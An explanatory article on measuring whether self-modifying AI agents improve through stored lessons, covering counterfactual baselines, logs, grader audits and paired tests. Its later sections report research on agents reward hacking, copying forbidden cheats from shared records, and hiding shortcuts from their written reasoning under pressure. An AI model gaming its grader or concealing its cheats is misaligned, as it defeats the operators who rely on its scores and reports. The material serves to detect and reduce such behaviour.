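# Measuring whether self-modifying agents get better as they accumulate lessons

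## What it means for an agent to improve through its own lessons

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, memory and tools that let it carry out tasks such as answering customers or repairing software. Many agents start every task from the same state. Others write down guidance from their own work and read it back later, such as a rule about how a database labels its dates or a warning about a tool that fails without an error message. Each piece of guidance is a *lesson*, and all the lessons an agent holds at one moment form its *lesson store*. The underlying language model, the *base model*, does not change. The agent keeps what it learns in text and files, which people can read, edit and delete.

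Researchers call these agents self-evolving or self-modifying. Work on them belongs to the larger field of recursive self-improvement, which aims to build systems whose improvements make them better at improving further. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) cautions that repeated optimisation alone does not show that a system has this ability. Operators usually want to know something simpler, whether writing lessons has made the agent better at its job. It can also make the agent worse or have no effect. In *The State of Agent Memory*, Bronsdon (2026) cites a study in which, after facts had changed, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 and an agent with no memory scored 0.31. In *Agentics*, the developer theahura (2026), whose company had built a product on the idea, found no benefit on software tasks from letting agents search their old transcripts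 when they had other context to work from.

### The learning loop

A hypothetical agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It receives 200 requests a day and revises its lessons every night. All numbers about this agent are invented. A request counts as a success if the agent settles it correctly without human help, and as reopened if the customer comes back because the result was wrong.

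On Monday a customer returns a kettle that she bought in a discounted bundle with a toaster. The agent subtracts the whole discount from the kettle's price, so it refunds too little. On Thursday she writes again and a clerk pays the difference. This correction is the agent's feedback, and it comes three days after the refund. Until then the case looks like a success, and a nightly revision could draw the wrong lesson from it. On Thursday night the agent reads the case record with the clerk's correction and writes a lesson that a bundle discount should be shared among the items in proportion to their prices. When another bundle return arrives the next week, the agent searches its lesson store, finds the lesson and follows it.

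Commercial agents run on much the same cycle. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how an event wakes the agent, the agent does the task in a session, and it finally saves information about what happened.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, a test environment for agents of this kind, express the loop as an update rule. With their symbols partly spelled out, it reads:

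H(t+1) = U(H(t), tasks, records, feedback)

H(t) is the state, at step t, of everything in the agent that can change. For the refund agent, this is the lesson store on day t. The tasks are that day's 200 requests, the records are the messages and tool calls, and the feedback is whatever has arrived by the end of the day. U is the agent's own method for revising H(t), and anything it adds, rewrites or deletes is an *update*. The base model M does not appear in the rule because the loop does not alter it. The whole agent at step t is the pair (M, H(t)). An operator can save a frozen copy of H(t), called a *snapshot*, and use it to test that day's agent later without altering it.

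Nothing in the rule requires H(t+1) to be better than H(t). The base model often does the revising, with the same blind spots it had during the tasks. The rule is also recursive, because today's lessons affect how the agent handles today's requests, and those requests become the evidence for tonight's revision. If the agent follows a bad lesson on every bundle return, its records will contain no example of a better way to handle one. For this reason, two copies that start with the same store can end up with very different ones.

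Agents also differ in when they apply U. Some revise after every task, some after a batch, and others go over the same tasks several times. Zheng and colleagues treat this timing as an experimental variable, since a gain may come mostly from the variety of cases behind each update rather than from the revision method.

A stored lesson has no effect until the agent retrieves it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that held a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six memory entries before seeing each task. It selected the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when one was available, about a quarter. Counting the stored lessons would have overstated what the agent could use.

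### Forms of lesson

Developers' names for lessons overlap, and one agent may keep several kinds. The examples below are invented ones for the refund agent.

| Form | What the agent keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | A sequence of steps that worked | "Find the order, check for an earlier refund, read the invoice, then calculate." |
| Reasoning note | A reflection on why an attempt failed or succeeded | "I underpaid because I took the full bundle discount off one item. Check how many items share a discount." |
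| Playbook | A standing document of strategies, which the agent edits entry by entry | "Damaged goods: ask for a photograph before offering a replacement." |
| Skill | A reusable procedure, often with code | A small program that divides a bundle discount and returns the amount due |
| Offline reorganisation ("dreaming") | A revised store, after a review of old notes and records between tasks | One rule on bundles in place of four notes, one of which contradicted the payment records |

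A lesson's form affects how many tasks a mistake can harm. A faulty workflow for bundles harms only tasks that involve bundles. Some agents go beyond lessons in this sense and rewrite their own tools or the software that runs them. Zheng and colleagues point out that one harmful change of this kind can affect many unrelated tasks. Form also affects how reliably a lesson works once the agent has found it. Code divides a discount the same way each time, whereas a written note depends on the base model interpreting it as intended.

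### Anthropic's experiments with agent memory

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, describes one current system. Anthropic defines memory as knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. This excludes changes to the model's weights and anything Claude picks up within a single conversation.

PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean account of the article, describes four layers of agent memory. The bottom layer is transcripts, the raw record of requests, actions and observations. The second is notes, which the agent selects from experience as worth keeping, and the third is larger structures such as a wiki of linked pages. The top layer is a short text that the software loads at the start of every session, so the agent has it even when nothing would have prompted it to search. But a wrong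 note in that layer also enters every session, as 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a longer account in Chinese, explains. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its automatic memory.

The experiment nearest to an operator's question used a database task from Continual Learning Bench 1.0. The agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it is told the correct one and may write a memory for later questions. Each question starts a new session, so only the memory directory carries over. PyTorchKR reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an average reward of 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 0.644 and 0.833. Since the base model is the same within each pair, the gaps of 0.183 and 0.189 are good evidence that memory helped on this task. But the feedback was unusually generous, since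 a shop's refund agent isn't told the right answer to every case.

The older Opus 5 reached about the same score with memory, but it started from a baseline of 0.564, so its notes added more, about 0.26. The final scores alone don't show this difference.

The models wrote very different notes. According to 机器之心, Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of unchecked guesses and read its memory before fewer than half of its answers. When the researchers told it to read the files first and then test each guess explicitly, its score nearly doubled. (Lorica reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for an older model, apparently in the same test.) Opus 5 was the first model to record, in most of its entries, a rule along with the grounds for believing it. But instructions about note-taking can also hurt performance. When Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 were told to record only failures, both lost most of their gains from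 memory. These instruction changes are firmer evidence than the comparisons between models, because the base model stayed the same.

That caution applies to the article's most quoted result. Two models played the video game *Pokémon Red* for about 10,000 steps each, with a folder for notes. Sonnet 3.7 made a file for almost every battle, item and character, 413 in all, and won one badge, the game's mark of progress. Fable 5 kept ten files and won four badges. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the two sets of notes at about 978,000 and 43,400 characters. Sonnet 3.7's detailed notes kept going stale as the game changed, and it spent more and more effort on upkeep. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Stale notes clearly held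 it back, but we can't tell how much from the badges, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have gone further with any notes.

A simpler example from the same game involves a single wrong note. The player must cross Mt. Moon from west to east, and a one-way ledge near the entrance drops back to the earlier road. Claude used a building near the mountain as a landmark and wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side. When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already passed the mountain and marked the crossing as done. It then fell down the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude decided that it had only walked too far west, and it kept the wrong note.

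The researchers then ran a dreaming pass over that memory folder. Claude compared the notes with the transcript, caught the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it went back through the mountain and reached the next city, whereas with the wrong one it fell three times, turned back and never arrived. Both runs used the same model with different notes, so the harm is easy to attribute to the wrong note. However, this is one game, and the researchers chose a folder that they knew to be wrong. The repair also depended on a transcript that contained the correct information. If the refund agent had misread a policy and no record contradicted its reading, a nightly review would have found nothing to correct.

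### The missing alternative

Suppose the refund agent kept no lessons in March and started writing them in April. It succeeded on 70% of requests in March and on 78% in June (invented figures). It is natural to call the eight points improvement. But to isolate the effect of the lessons, the operator needs a different comparison: how the agent did in June, against how the same agent would have done in June, on the same requests, without its lessons. Writing S for the success rate and D(t) for the tasks of period t, the effect is

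effect of lessons = S(M, H(t), D(t)) − S(M, no lessons, D(t))

The change since March mixes this effect with everything else:

June score − March score = (June with lessons − June without) + (June without − March score)

The second bracket is what would have happened anyway. Perhaps the shop simplified its returns policy in May, or the customers with tangled Christmas orders had all gone by June. The same rise of eight points fits each of these invented cases:

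| June score with lessons | June score without lessons | Effect of lessons | Change that would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 71% | +7 points | +1 point |
| 78% | 78% | 0 | +8 points |
| 78% | 81% | −3 points | +11 points |

In the last row, the agent's lessons are hurting its performance even though its chart goes up. The chart can also go down while the lessons help. If June's requests are much harder than March's, useful lessons may only slow the decline.

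An agent handles a customer's refund once, either with a given lesson or without it, so nobody can observe how the same request would have gone in the other case. Epidemiologists have the same problem with a patient who took a drug, and they call the unseen outcome the counterfactual. In a test environment, the operator can approximate it by running two copies of the agent on identical tasks, one with its lessons and one without. Lorica recommends comparing the agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks. A copy whose lesson store is empty or disabled is called the *lessons-off version*. In live use, the operator has to estimate the counterfactual.

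*Improvement* means that an agent gets better results on tasks it has not learned from than it would have without its lessons. Repeating Monday's kettle return would not test this, because the agent already has the answer and will get the refund right. A new bundle return is a fairer test, and a *held-out task*, which is used only for testing and which the agent may not learn from, is fairer still.

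One of Anthropic's results shows why the condition is needed. Several Claude agents building a wiki from a set of contracts wrote to one shared table and overwrote each other's work. Briefs written from that wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then reflected on the failures and rewrote the instructions for building the wiki. By Lorica's account, the rebuilt version, with a page for each contract, captured all 57. The new instructions may well be better, but they were tested on the same task whose failures Claude had learned from, so the rise from 41 to 57 doesn't show how well they would work on other contracts.

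### Improvement, regression, drift and noise

An agent's score can change by chance. If the refund agent handles 200 requests a day and succeeds on each with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others, its daily success rate has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about three percentage points. The rate will then fall between 69% and 81% on roughly 95 days in 100, even if the agent doesn't change. Two days' rates will differ by seven points or more in roughly one pair of days in ten, so a rise from 72% on Monday to 79% on Tuesday is weak evidence of learning. The true spread is probably wider, because real requests aren't fully independent. One late courier, for example, can produce thirty similar complaints. Over a month of 6,000 requests, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.6 points. The eight-point rise from March to June is therefore too large to be noise of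 this kind, but the larger sample doesn't show what caused it.

A *regression* is a loss of performance or safety caused by an update, so it should be measured against the agent as it was before that update. Suppose that on one fixed set of new requests, the agent succeeds on 71% with lessons off, 80% with Tuesday's store, and 77% with Wednesday's store (invented figures, ignoring noise). The lessons as a whole add six points, but Tuesday night's update lowered the success rate by three. An operator who compares the agent only with its lessons-off version will keep the bad update. Zheng and colleagues found similar regressions in their tests, where useful intermediate snapshots sometimes collapsed later in the run. A regression is also called *forgetting* when the agent loses an ability it had earlier, such as handling gift cards.

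*Drift* is a gradual change in behaviour that nobody chose, whether or not scores change. Over the spring, the refund agent might start to offer store credit first and a card refund only when the customer objects. If the shop's policy allows either, each customer who accepts credit counts as a success. The habit could form over several nightly updates, as a note about one customer who was happy with credit becomes a general tip and a later revision moves that tip to the top of the playbook. The success rate could stay at 78% or even rise, and the shop would learn of the change from its accounts or a customer's complaint.

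## Recording versions and choosing what to score

The shop would notice the drift towards store credit much sooner if it logged which remedy the agent offered first on each request and which lessons the agent had just read. Anything the operator doesn't save at the time is usually lost, because the nightly revision overwrites the old lesson store and suppliers withdraw old base models.

### What to log

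The operator needs a change log with an entry for every update and a task log with an entry for every request. Each task entry identifies the snapshot the agent was using, which links the two logs.

| What to log | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| A dated snapshot after every update | How would last month's agent handle today's requests? |
| The text of each change, with the cases behind it | Which sentence did the harm, and what was the evidence for it? |
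| The exact base model version | Did the score move because the supplier changed the model? |
| Tools and settings | Did a new tool cause the change, rather than a new lesson? |
| Lessons retrieved in each task | Did the agent have the right lesson in front of it when it failed? |
| Task type and difficulty, judged before the attempt | Did the agent improve, or did the requests get easier? |
| Grader version | Did the work change, or only the marking? |
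| Human interventions | How much of the success was the agent's own? |

A snapshot has to hold everything the agent can change, including the search index over its lessons, since changing the index can change which tasks a lesson comes up in. It is worth restoring an old snapshot now and then and running a few requests through it, because a broken snapshot can otherwise go unnoticed until someone needs it.

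The text of a change is more useful with a note of where the lesson came from and when it should apply. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry experience from one research problem to the next, found that agents applied old lessons too broadly. Agents also replaced a strong early solution because of unreliable test results. The study proposes recording where each memory came from and when to use it, but did not test whether this helps.

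The log should include the agent's tools, even if nobody thinks of them as part of the learning. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* has 802 tasks in which the operator's side of the agent gains new tools, skills or specialist helper agents in stages. Some agents got worse at tasks they had already solved, although their base models were unchanged and they carried no experience forward. In the worst case, after helper agents were added, the benchmark's measure of change on earlier tasks was −34.7%. An operator who added a tool and a lesson in the same week, but logged only the lesson, would probably blame the lesson for a drop like this. The recorded settings should also include the agent's instructions for keeping its memory, which Lorica advises revisiting whenever the base model changes.

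Each request's difficulty should be rated before the agent attempts it, because knowing the result influences the rating. Suppose a bad update makes the agent fail on forty easy bundle returns. A clerk who rates them afterwards, knowing the agent failed, will tend to call them hard, and the agent will appear in the log to struggle only with hard requests. Fixed rules applied to the order and the customer's first message avoid this and make it possible to adjust later for a changing mix of tasks.

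Here is one entry from the refund agent's task log, with every detail invented:

```
Case               R-20614, Tuesday 9 June 2026, 10:42
Task type          Bundle return, one item of three
Difficulty         3 of 5, set by intake rules before the attempt
Snapshot           store-2026-06-08
Base model         supplier's dated version, 12 May 2026
Tools, settings    payments tool 2.3; memory instructions 7;
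                   at most 5 lessons per task
Lessons retrieved  L-041 (share bundle discount by price), L-017
Matched, not shown L-052 (check for an earlier refund)
Action             Offered card refund first; paid 31.50
Agent's report     "Settled in full"
Payment record     31.50 paid to original card, 9 June
Tokens             18,400 processed; 9,100 billed at full price
Human help         One question to a clerk, 2 minutes
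Grader             Version 3: success, 9 June
Follow-up          Not reopened by 23 June
```

The agent's report and the payment record have separate lines because they can disagree. The follow-up has its own date because a correction can come days later, as with the kettle. The operator should add late results as new lines and leave the first verdict in place, so that readers can still see what the agent knew when it wrote a lesson. Lessons that matched but did not reach the agent are easy to leave out, but recording them lets the operator tell a bad lesson from a bad search. The retrieval lines also help trace a run of failures to one lesson.

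### Choosing outcomes

For the refund agent, success could mean that payment records show the right customer received the right amount, and that the customer did not reopen the case within 14 days. The operator should also track cost, human help, consistency across repeated requests, and rare serious errors such as paying twice. It is best to set these definitions before looking at any results, because with five outcomes and a dozen task types, at least one result will almost certainly appear to improve by chance.

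### Valuing memory by the help it saves

If an agent already succeeds at nearly every task, its success rate has little room to rise as it learns. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) instead measures how much help an agent needs. Its tasks are puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. Each of 25 puzzles appears eight times in a stream of 200 rounds, often after a long gap. The input grid is new each time, so an agent can benefit from remembering a puzzle's rule but not its earlier answers.

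The agent may submit an answer, and it learns only whether the answer was right. It may also request a worked example. Each wrong answer and each example uses one unit of the budget, with a limit of eight of each, and a puzzle that the agent fails to solve counts as the full 16. If an agent solves one puzzle with four units and fails another, it has used 25% and 100% of its budgets, an average of 62.5%, and its success rate is 50%.

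Lenton and colleagues ran each agent against a twin whose memory they wiped before every puzzle, which is a lessons-off version in all but name. If the twin uses an average share U₀ of its budget and the learning agent uses U, the share saved is

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

After the stream, the researchers froze the agent and calculated S on fresh examples of the 25 familiar puzzles and on 100 puzzles it had never seen. They ran each test four times to average out randomness. For the stream, they divided the saving by U₀ − U*, where U* is the budget that an agent with perfect memory would use, since even that agent must use some budget when a puzzle first appears. On either measure, an agent that does worse than its copy with wiped memory gets a negative score.

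The table gives S on the familiar puzzles for two base models.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the examples already paid for | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Store one checked program per puzzle, by a fixed procedure | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Agent framework as shipped | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| The same, with a request to save liberally after each puzzle | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| The same, with instructions to write, check, save and reuse a program | 0.03 | 0.74 |

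As shipped, the framework did worse with both models than a simple cache of old examples. GLM's success rate would not have revealed this, because it solved nearly every puzzle. After seeing every puzzle, GLM still used 13.6% of the budget per solved puzzle, compared with 17.5% for a copy whose memory had been wiped. An agent with perfect memory would have used none. Asking for more notes changed little, but telling GLM exactly what to keep nearly tripled the saving. With the same guidance, GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model, had savings of 0.62 to 0.72 across three frameworks. The guidance alone produced no measurable saving for Qwen on the familiar puzzles, but Qwen's saving was 0.34 when GLM wrote Qwen's notes and both models had the guidance.

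On the unseen puzzles, no framework saved a measurable amount under any instructions. Improvement was possible, because training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM saved 0.29 on the same puzzles. The written lessons helped agents repeat tasks they had already seen but did not make them better at solving new puzzles. However, the tests used abstract puzzles and mostly small models, and lessons about a shop's own rules might carry over more easily.

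With GPT-6 Luna and no extra instructions, none of the three frameworks showed measurable savings on either test, and Lenton and colleagues had to read the stored files to learn why. In prime-agent, an entry was kept for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, and the agent never did. In openclaw, nothing was ever promoted to long-term memory. In hermes-agent, skills were loaded every time a puzzle returned, but they contained only general advice. Each framework would need a different fix, and an operator could not tell from the scores alone which one it needed.

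*Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent, reports that in the same experiment hermes-agent solved 52% of the 46 returns where it retrieved a note naming the puzzle, compared with 81% of the other 129. The notes may have got in the way, or the agent may have written them mostly about puzzles it found hard. A difficulty rating made in advance can distinguish between these explanations.

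The refund agent could have a budget of the same kind. For example, a question to a clerk might use one unit, a wrong refund four, and a case handed over entirely eight (these numbers are invented). If the lessons-off version averages 2.0 units per bundle return and the learning agent averages 1.2, the lessons save 0.8 units, or 40%. The operator should report the units saved as well as the percentage because, as Lenton and colleagues point out, cutting budget use from 2% to 1% saves half, while cutting it from 100% to 90% saves only a tenth.

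### Counting tokens

Continual-ARC penalizes outside help but not computation, so an agent could reason at great length without a penalty. In a shop, that extra reasoning costs money. It also makes the success rate harder to interpret. A lesson such as "work out every refund three times and compare" may raise success only because the agent does more work, and the lessons-off version might do just as well with the same extra tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Giving both versions the same token budget would show whether the lesson helps beyond adding work.

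*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. Five agents attempted an easy computer task three times in a row, then two variants with details such as file names changed. The agent OpenClaw succeeded 96.7% of the time and GenericAgent 95.0%, but on the third attempt OpenClaw used an average of 1,119,000 tokens and GenericAgent 64,000. On one task the gap was 31.2-fold.

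Jiang and colleagues use the term "pseudo-evolution" for an agent that keeps completing tasks without using fewer tokens or becoming more reliable with practice. They apply it to OpenClaw, which used about as many tokens on the third attempt at a typical task as on the first. That label is debatable, because OpenClaw's average use fell from 1,905,000 tokens to 1,119,000 and was even lower on the two variants. A few tasks that use many tokens can pull the average away from the typical case, so an operator should look at both.

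Falling token use is weak evidence of learning unless the agent is also tested on a variant of the task. GenericAgent's use fell from 199,000 tokens to 64,000 over the three identical attempts, then rose to 96,000 and 140,000 on the variants, so part of the saving came from having seen the exact task. An agent can also save tokens by skipping a check. Prompt caching, a supplier's discount for repeated text, lowers the bill even when the agent's method hasn't changed, so the log entry lists processed and billed tokens separately. Token use per request should also include a share of the nightly revision. In a hypothetical case, a revision that takes 400,000 tokens adds 2,000 to each request if the agent handles 200 requests a day.

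*SEA-Eval* also counts human interventions, such as corrections and undone commands, and treats a steady fall as a sign that the agent is learning what its user wants. For the refund agent, a fall could also mean that it has stopped asking for help when it should, or that the clerks have stopped checking its work, so somebody still needs to inspect some of the cases that went through without intervention.

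### Consistency and rare errors

A success rate of 60% can describe very different agents. One may always succeed on three kinds of request and always fail on two, while another succeeds three times in five on everything. The shop can route work around the first agent's weaknesses and can do little about the second's. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference by running each task several times. If p is the success rate on one task, its consistency is

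(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.2², or 0.04. Consistent failure counts as fully consistent, so this number means little without the success rate beside it. It also depends on the number of repeats. With five runs per task, as in their experiments, an agent that succeeds by a coin toss will average 0.2 rather than zero, and comparisons should keep the number of runs the same.

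For an agent that learns, the operator has to restore the same snapshot before each repeat. Otherwise the second run may benefit from the first.

Across 15 models released over two years, Rabanser and colleagues found much smaller gains in reliability than in accuracy. Most models handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". A lesson based on one customer's phrasing could make an agent more sensitive to wording, so some of the refund agent's repeat runs should paraphrase the request.

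Serious errors need to be reported separately. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety by multiplying the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of a breach, then subtracting the result from one. They rate severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that does catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks can still have an excellent average. In their simulated customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

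For the shop, the plain count is more useful than the formula. The shop should report how many times the agent paid the wrong person or revealed another customer's address, however good the month was otherwise. Even if 200 test requests produce no serious error, the true rate could be about 1.5%, since an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of handling 200 requests without a serious error (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 200 requests a day, that would average three serious errors daily.

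### How a score can rise without better work

The grader may be a set of rules, a clerk or another language model. If someone softens its instructions, or a supplier updates the model behind it, scores change even if the agent doesn't. A grader can also be wrong from the start. For their customer-service tests, Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found faults in the other 24, including incorrect answer keys. Accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks. A faulty answer key does more harm if the agent learns from it, because the agent will write lessons that fit the errors as well as getting a misleading score.

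Trusting the agent's own account causes a similar problem. If the refund agent closes a case with "refund issued" and the grader reads only that message, a failed payment counts as a success. The agent may be honestly mistaken, as Claude was in its note about Mt. Moon. The grader should check the payment record, which the agent can change only by making a payment.

Sometimes the agent learns to exploit the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a refund counts as successful whenever the customer doesn't write back, the agent might learn to end its messages in a way that discourages replies.

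In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how such cheats spread between agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could pass it only by using a trick that their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

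A lesson store shared by several agents resembles that record, since each agent reads about past work before it starts. But the effect was weaker in Vaid's closest test of written lessons, where a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. In that test, 39% cheated when the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% when it had not. When agents instead went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, the figures were 70% and 32%. The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins.

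Warnings reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent had named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. The operator of a shared store could post such a warning as soon as someone finds a flaw in the grader, and then repair the flaw.

Searching an agent's notes and reasoning for admissions of cheating is a poor way to count how often it cheats. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61%. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the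 model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure is the likely cause.

Google's run changed the model's weights, so it is unclear how far the result applies to written lessons. But if an operator marks the agent down for admitting shortcuts, or deletes every lesson that mentions one, the agent may stop recording shortcuts and still take them. It is harder to make records of payments, reopened cases and messages to customers look better without changing what the agent does.

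### Auditing the grader

The operator can check a grader against a fixed sample of cases that people have marked. For the refund agent, two clerks might each mark 200 closed cases from the order and payment records, without seeing the agent's summary, the grader's verdict or the other clerk's marks. A third person settles disagreements. The sample should include plenty of failures, with some near misses and known cheats, because a grader's leniency shows in how it marks bad work. The operator keeps the sample where the agent can't read it, and runs the grader over it every month and before any version change.

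Here are the invented results for two versions of the grader:

| Clerks' verdict | Cases | Passed by version 3 | Passed by version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 140 | 133 (95%) | 133 (95%) |
| Wrong refund | 60 | 12 (20%) | 24 (40%) |

Suppose the agent truly succeeds on 70% of live requests throughout. The reported success rate will be 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 20% = 72.5% under version 3 and 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 40% = 78.5% under version 4. The chart rises six points on the day of the switch, although the agent's work hasn't changed.

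The operator can also work backwards. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true success rate = (reported rate − pass rate for wrong refunds) / (pass rate for correct refunds − pass rate for wrong refunds)

For version 4 this gives (0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 70%. The estimate is rough, because the 40% comes from only 60 wrong refunds and has a margin of error of about 12 points. The change between grader versions is much more certain, since both marked the same cases. If the only verdicts to change were 12 wrong refunds that went from fail to pass, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 2,000 tries. When a new version is worth adopting anyway, the operator should run it over the stored cases from earlier months, so that every score on the chart comes from the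 same grader.

A frozen sample contains only the work of past agents. If the refund agent learns to write closing messages that get more wrong refunds past the grader, the grader's error rate on the old 200 cases won't change. So the clerks should also mark a small random batch of new cases each month, including both passes and failures. If version 3 of the grader still passes 20% of the wrong refunds in the frozen sample but passes 35% of those in the new batches, the agent may have found a weakness in the grader, or the new errors may be harder to spot. Reading the new errors should show which. Clerks' standards also shift over time, so it helps to slip twenty old cases into each batch and check whether they get the same marks.

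## Testing the agent with and without its lessons

Once the operator has a grader that agrees with the clerks, the most direct way to measure the lessons' effect is to run one snapshot of the agent on the same held-out tasks with and without its lessons.

### A paired test of one snapshot

For the refund agent, the operator could proceed like this:

1. Pick 200 incoming requests at random and have clerks handle them instead of the agent. Keep the records where the agent can't read them, and rebuild each case in a copy of the shop's systems where no real money moves.
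2. Restore two read-only copies of the snapshot. Empty the lesson store of one, and leave the base model, tools, instructions and token budget the same in both.
3. Run both copies on every task, with a fresh session each time. Alternate between them, so that a slow payment system or a change at the model's supplier affects both.
4. Grade the results without telling the grader which copy produced them.
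5. Compare the two results on each task before averaging anything.

Suppose the results are these (invented, like all the refund agent's figures):

| | Succeeds without lessons | Fails without lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with lessons | 126 | 30 |
| Fails with lessons | 18 | 26 |

The copy with lessons succeeds on 156 tasks (78%) and the other on 144 (72%). The whole difference comes from the 48 tasks on which they disagree. If b is the number solved only with lessons, c the number solved only without, and n the number of tasks, then

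gain = (b − c) / n = (30 − 18) / 200 = 6 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(48 − 0.72) / 200 = 3.4 points

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.7 to 12.7 points. The lessons probably help, but the result is also compatible with no effect. Without pairing, if each copy had received its own 200 tasks, the margin would have been about 8.5 points instead of 6.7. With 800 paired tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from 2.6 to 9.4 points.

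The 18 tasks that the agent solved only without lessons are worth reading one by one. If most of them involve gift cards, a lesson about gift cards may be causing the failures, and the operator can test this on new gift-card tasks.

Some of the 48 disagreements will be due to chance. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran an agent with no memory three times on 812 web tasks. It passed 65.4% of them at least once but only 43.3% every time, so its result varied between runs on about 22% of the tasks. The operator can measure this variation by running a second lessons-off copy and comparing it with the first. If those two disagree on 40 tasks, split 21 to 19, then chance probably explains most of the 48 disagreements too. Chance disagreements favor each copy about equally often, so they widen the interval without biasing the gain.

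Repeating each task, say five times per copy, averages out much of this luck. For each task, the operator subtracts the success rate without lessons from the rate with them. The mean of the 200 differences is the gain, and their standard deviation divided by √200 is its standard error. Treating the repeats as 1,000 separate tasks would be a mistake, because all five runs of a task share the same customer and order.

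### Comparing with an agent that never learned

An agent whose store is empty can still differ from one that never learned. It may waste effort searching for lessons, follow instructions about note-taking, or use a tool that it rewrote earlier. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 78% of the 200 tasks with its lessons and 72% with its store emptied, while a version that never had a memory succeeds on 74%. The contents of the store then add six points, but the learning agent as a whole is only four points better than the version without memory, because its memory machinery lowers the success rate by two points. An operator deciding whether to keep this store needs the six-point figure, while one deciding whether to run a learning agent at all needs the four-point figure.

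*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons. In its benchmark, EvoPathBench, agents trade in a simulated market built from public price records and generated data with similar patterns. The benchmark contains 1,800 streams of five trading episodes each, and an agent may update its lessons after every episode. The researchers take a snapshot of the agent at the start and after each update opportunity, then run read-only copies of all six snapshots on held-out episodes. The score is the return on the agent's starting wealth, minus penalties for breaking trading rules or letting its wealth fall too far below its peak.

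In one third of the streams, all five episodes pose the same kind of problem, such as a lasting trend or a price that returns to its underlying value. (The others test whether the agent keeps an ability after unrelated learning and whether it revises a rule that has stopped working.) The researchers then test the final snapshot on two kinds of new episode. "Near" episodes have new price paths and settings but otherwise resemble the training episodes. "Transfer" episodes also change how the agent receives market information or which opponents it trades against.

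The table shows five of the methods. The figures appear to be percentage points of starting wealth.

| Method | Near, against an agent that never learned | Transfer, against an agent that never learned | Held-out episodes, lessons on against lessons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.597 | +0.537 | +1.238 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.822 | +0.293 | +0.450 |
| SkillOpt | +0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 |
| SkillGrad | +0.555 | −0.383 | +0.005 |
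| Single-evidence memory | −0.460 | −0.166 | −0.208 |

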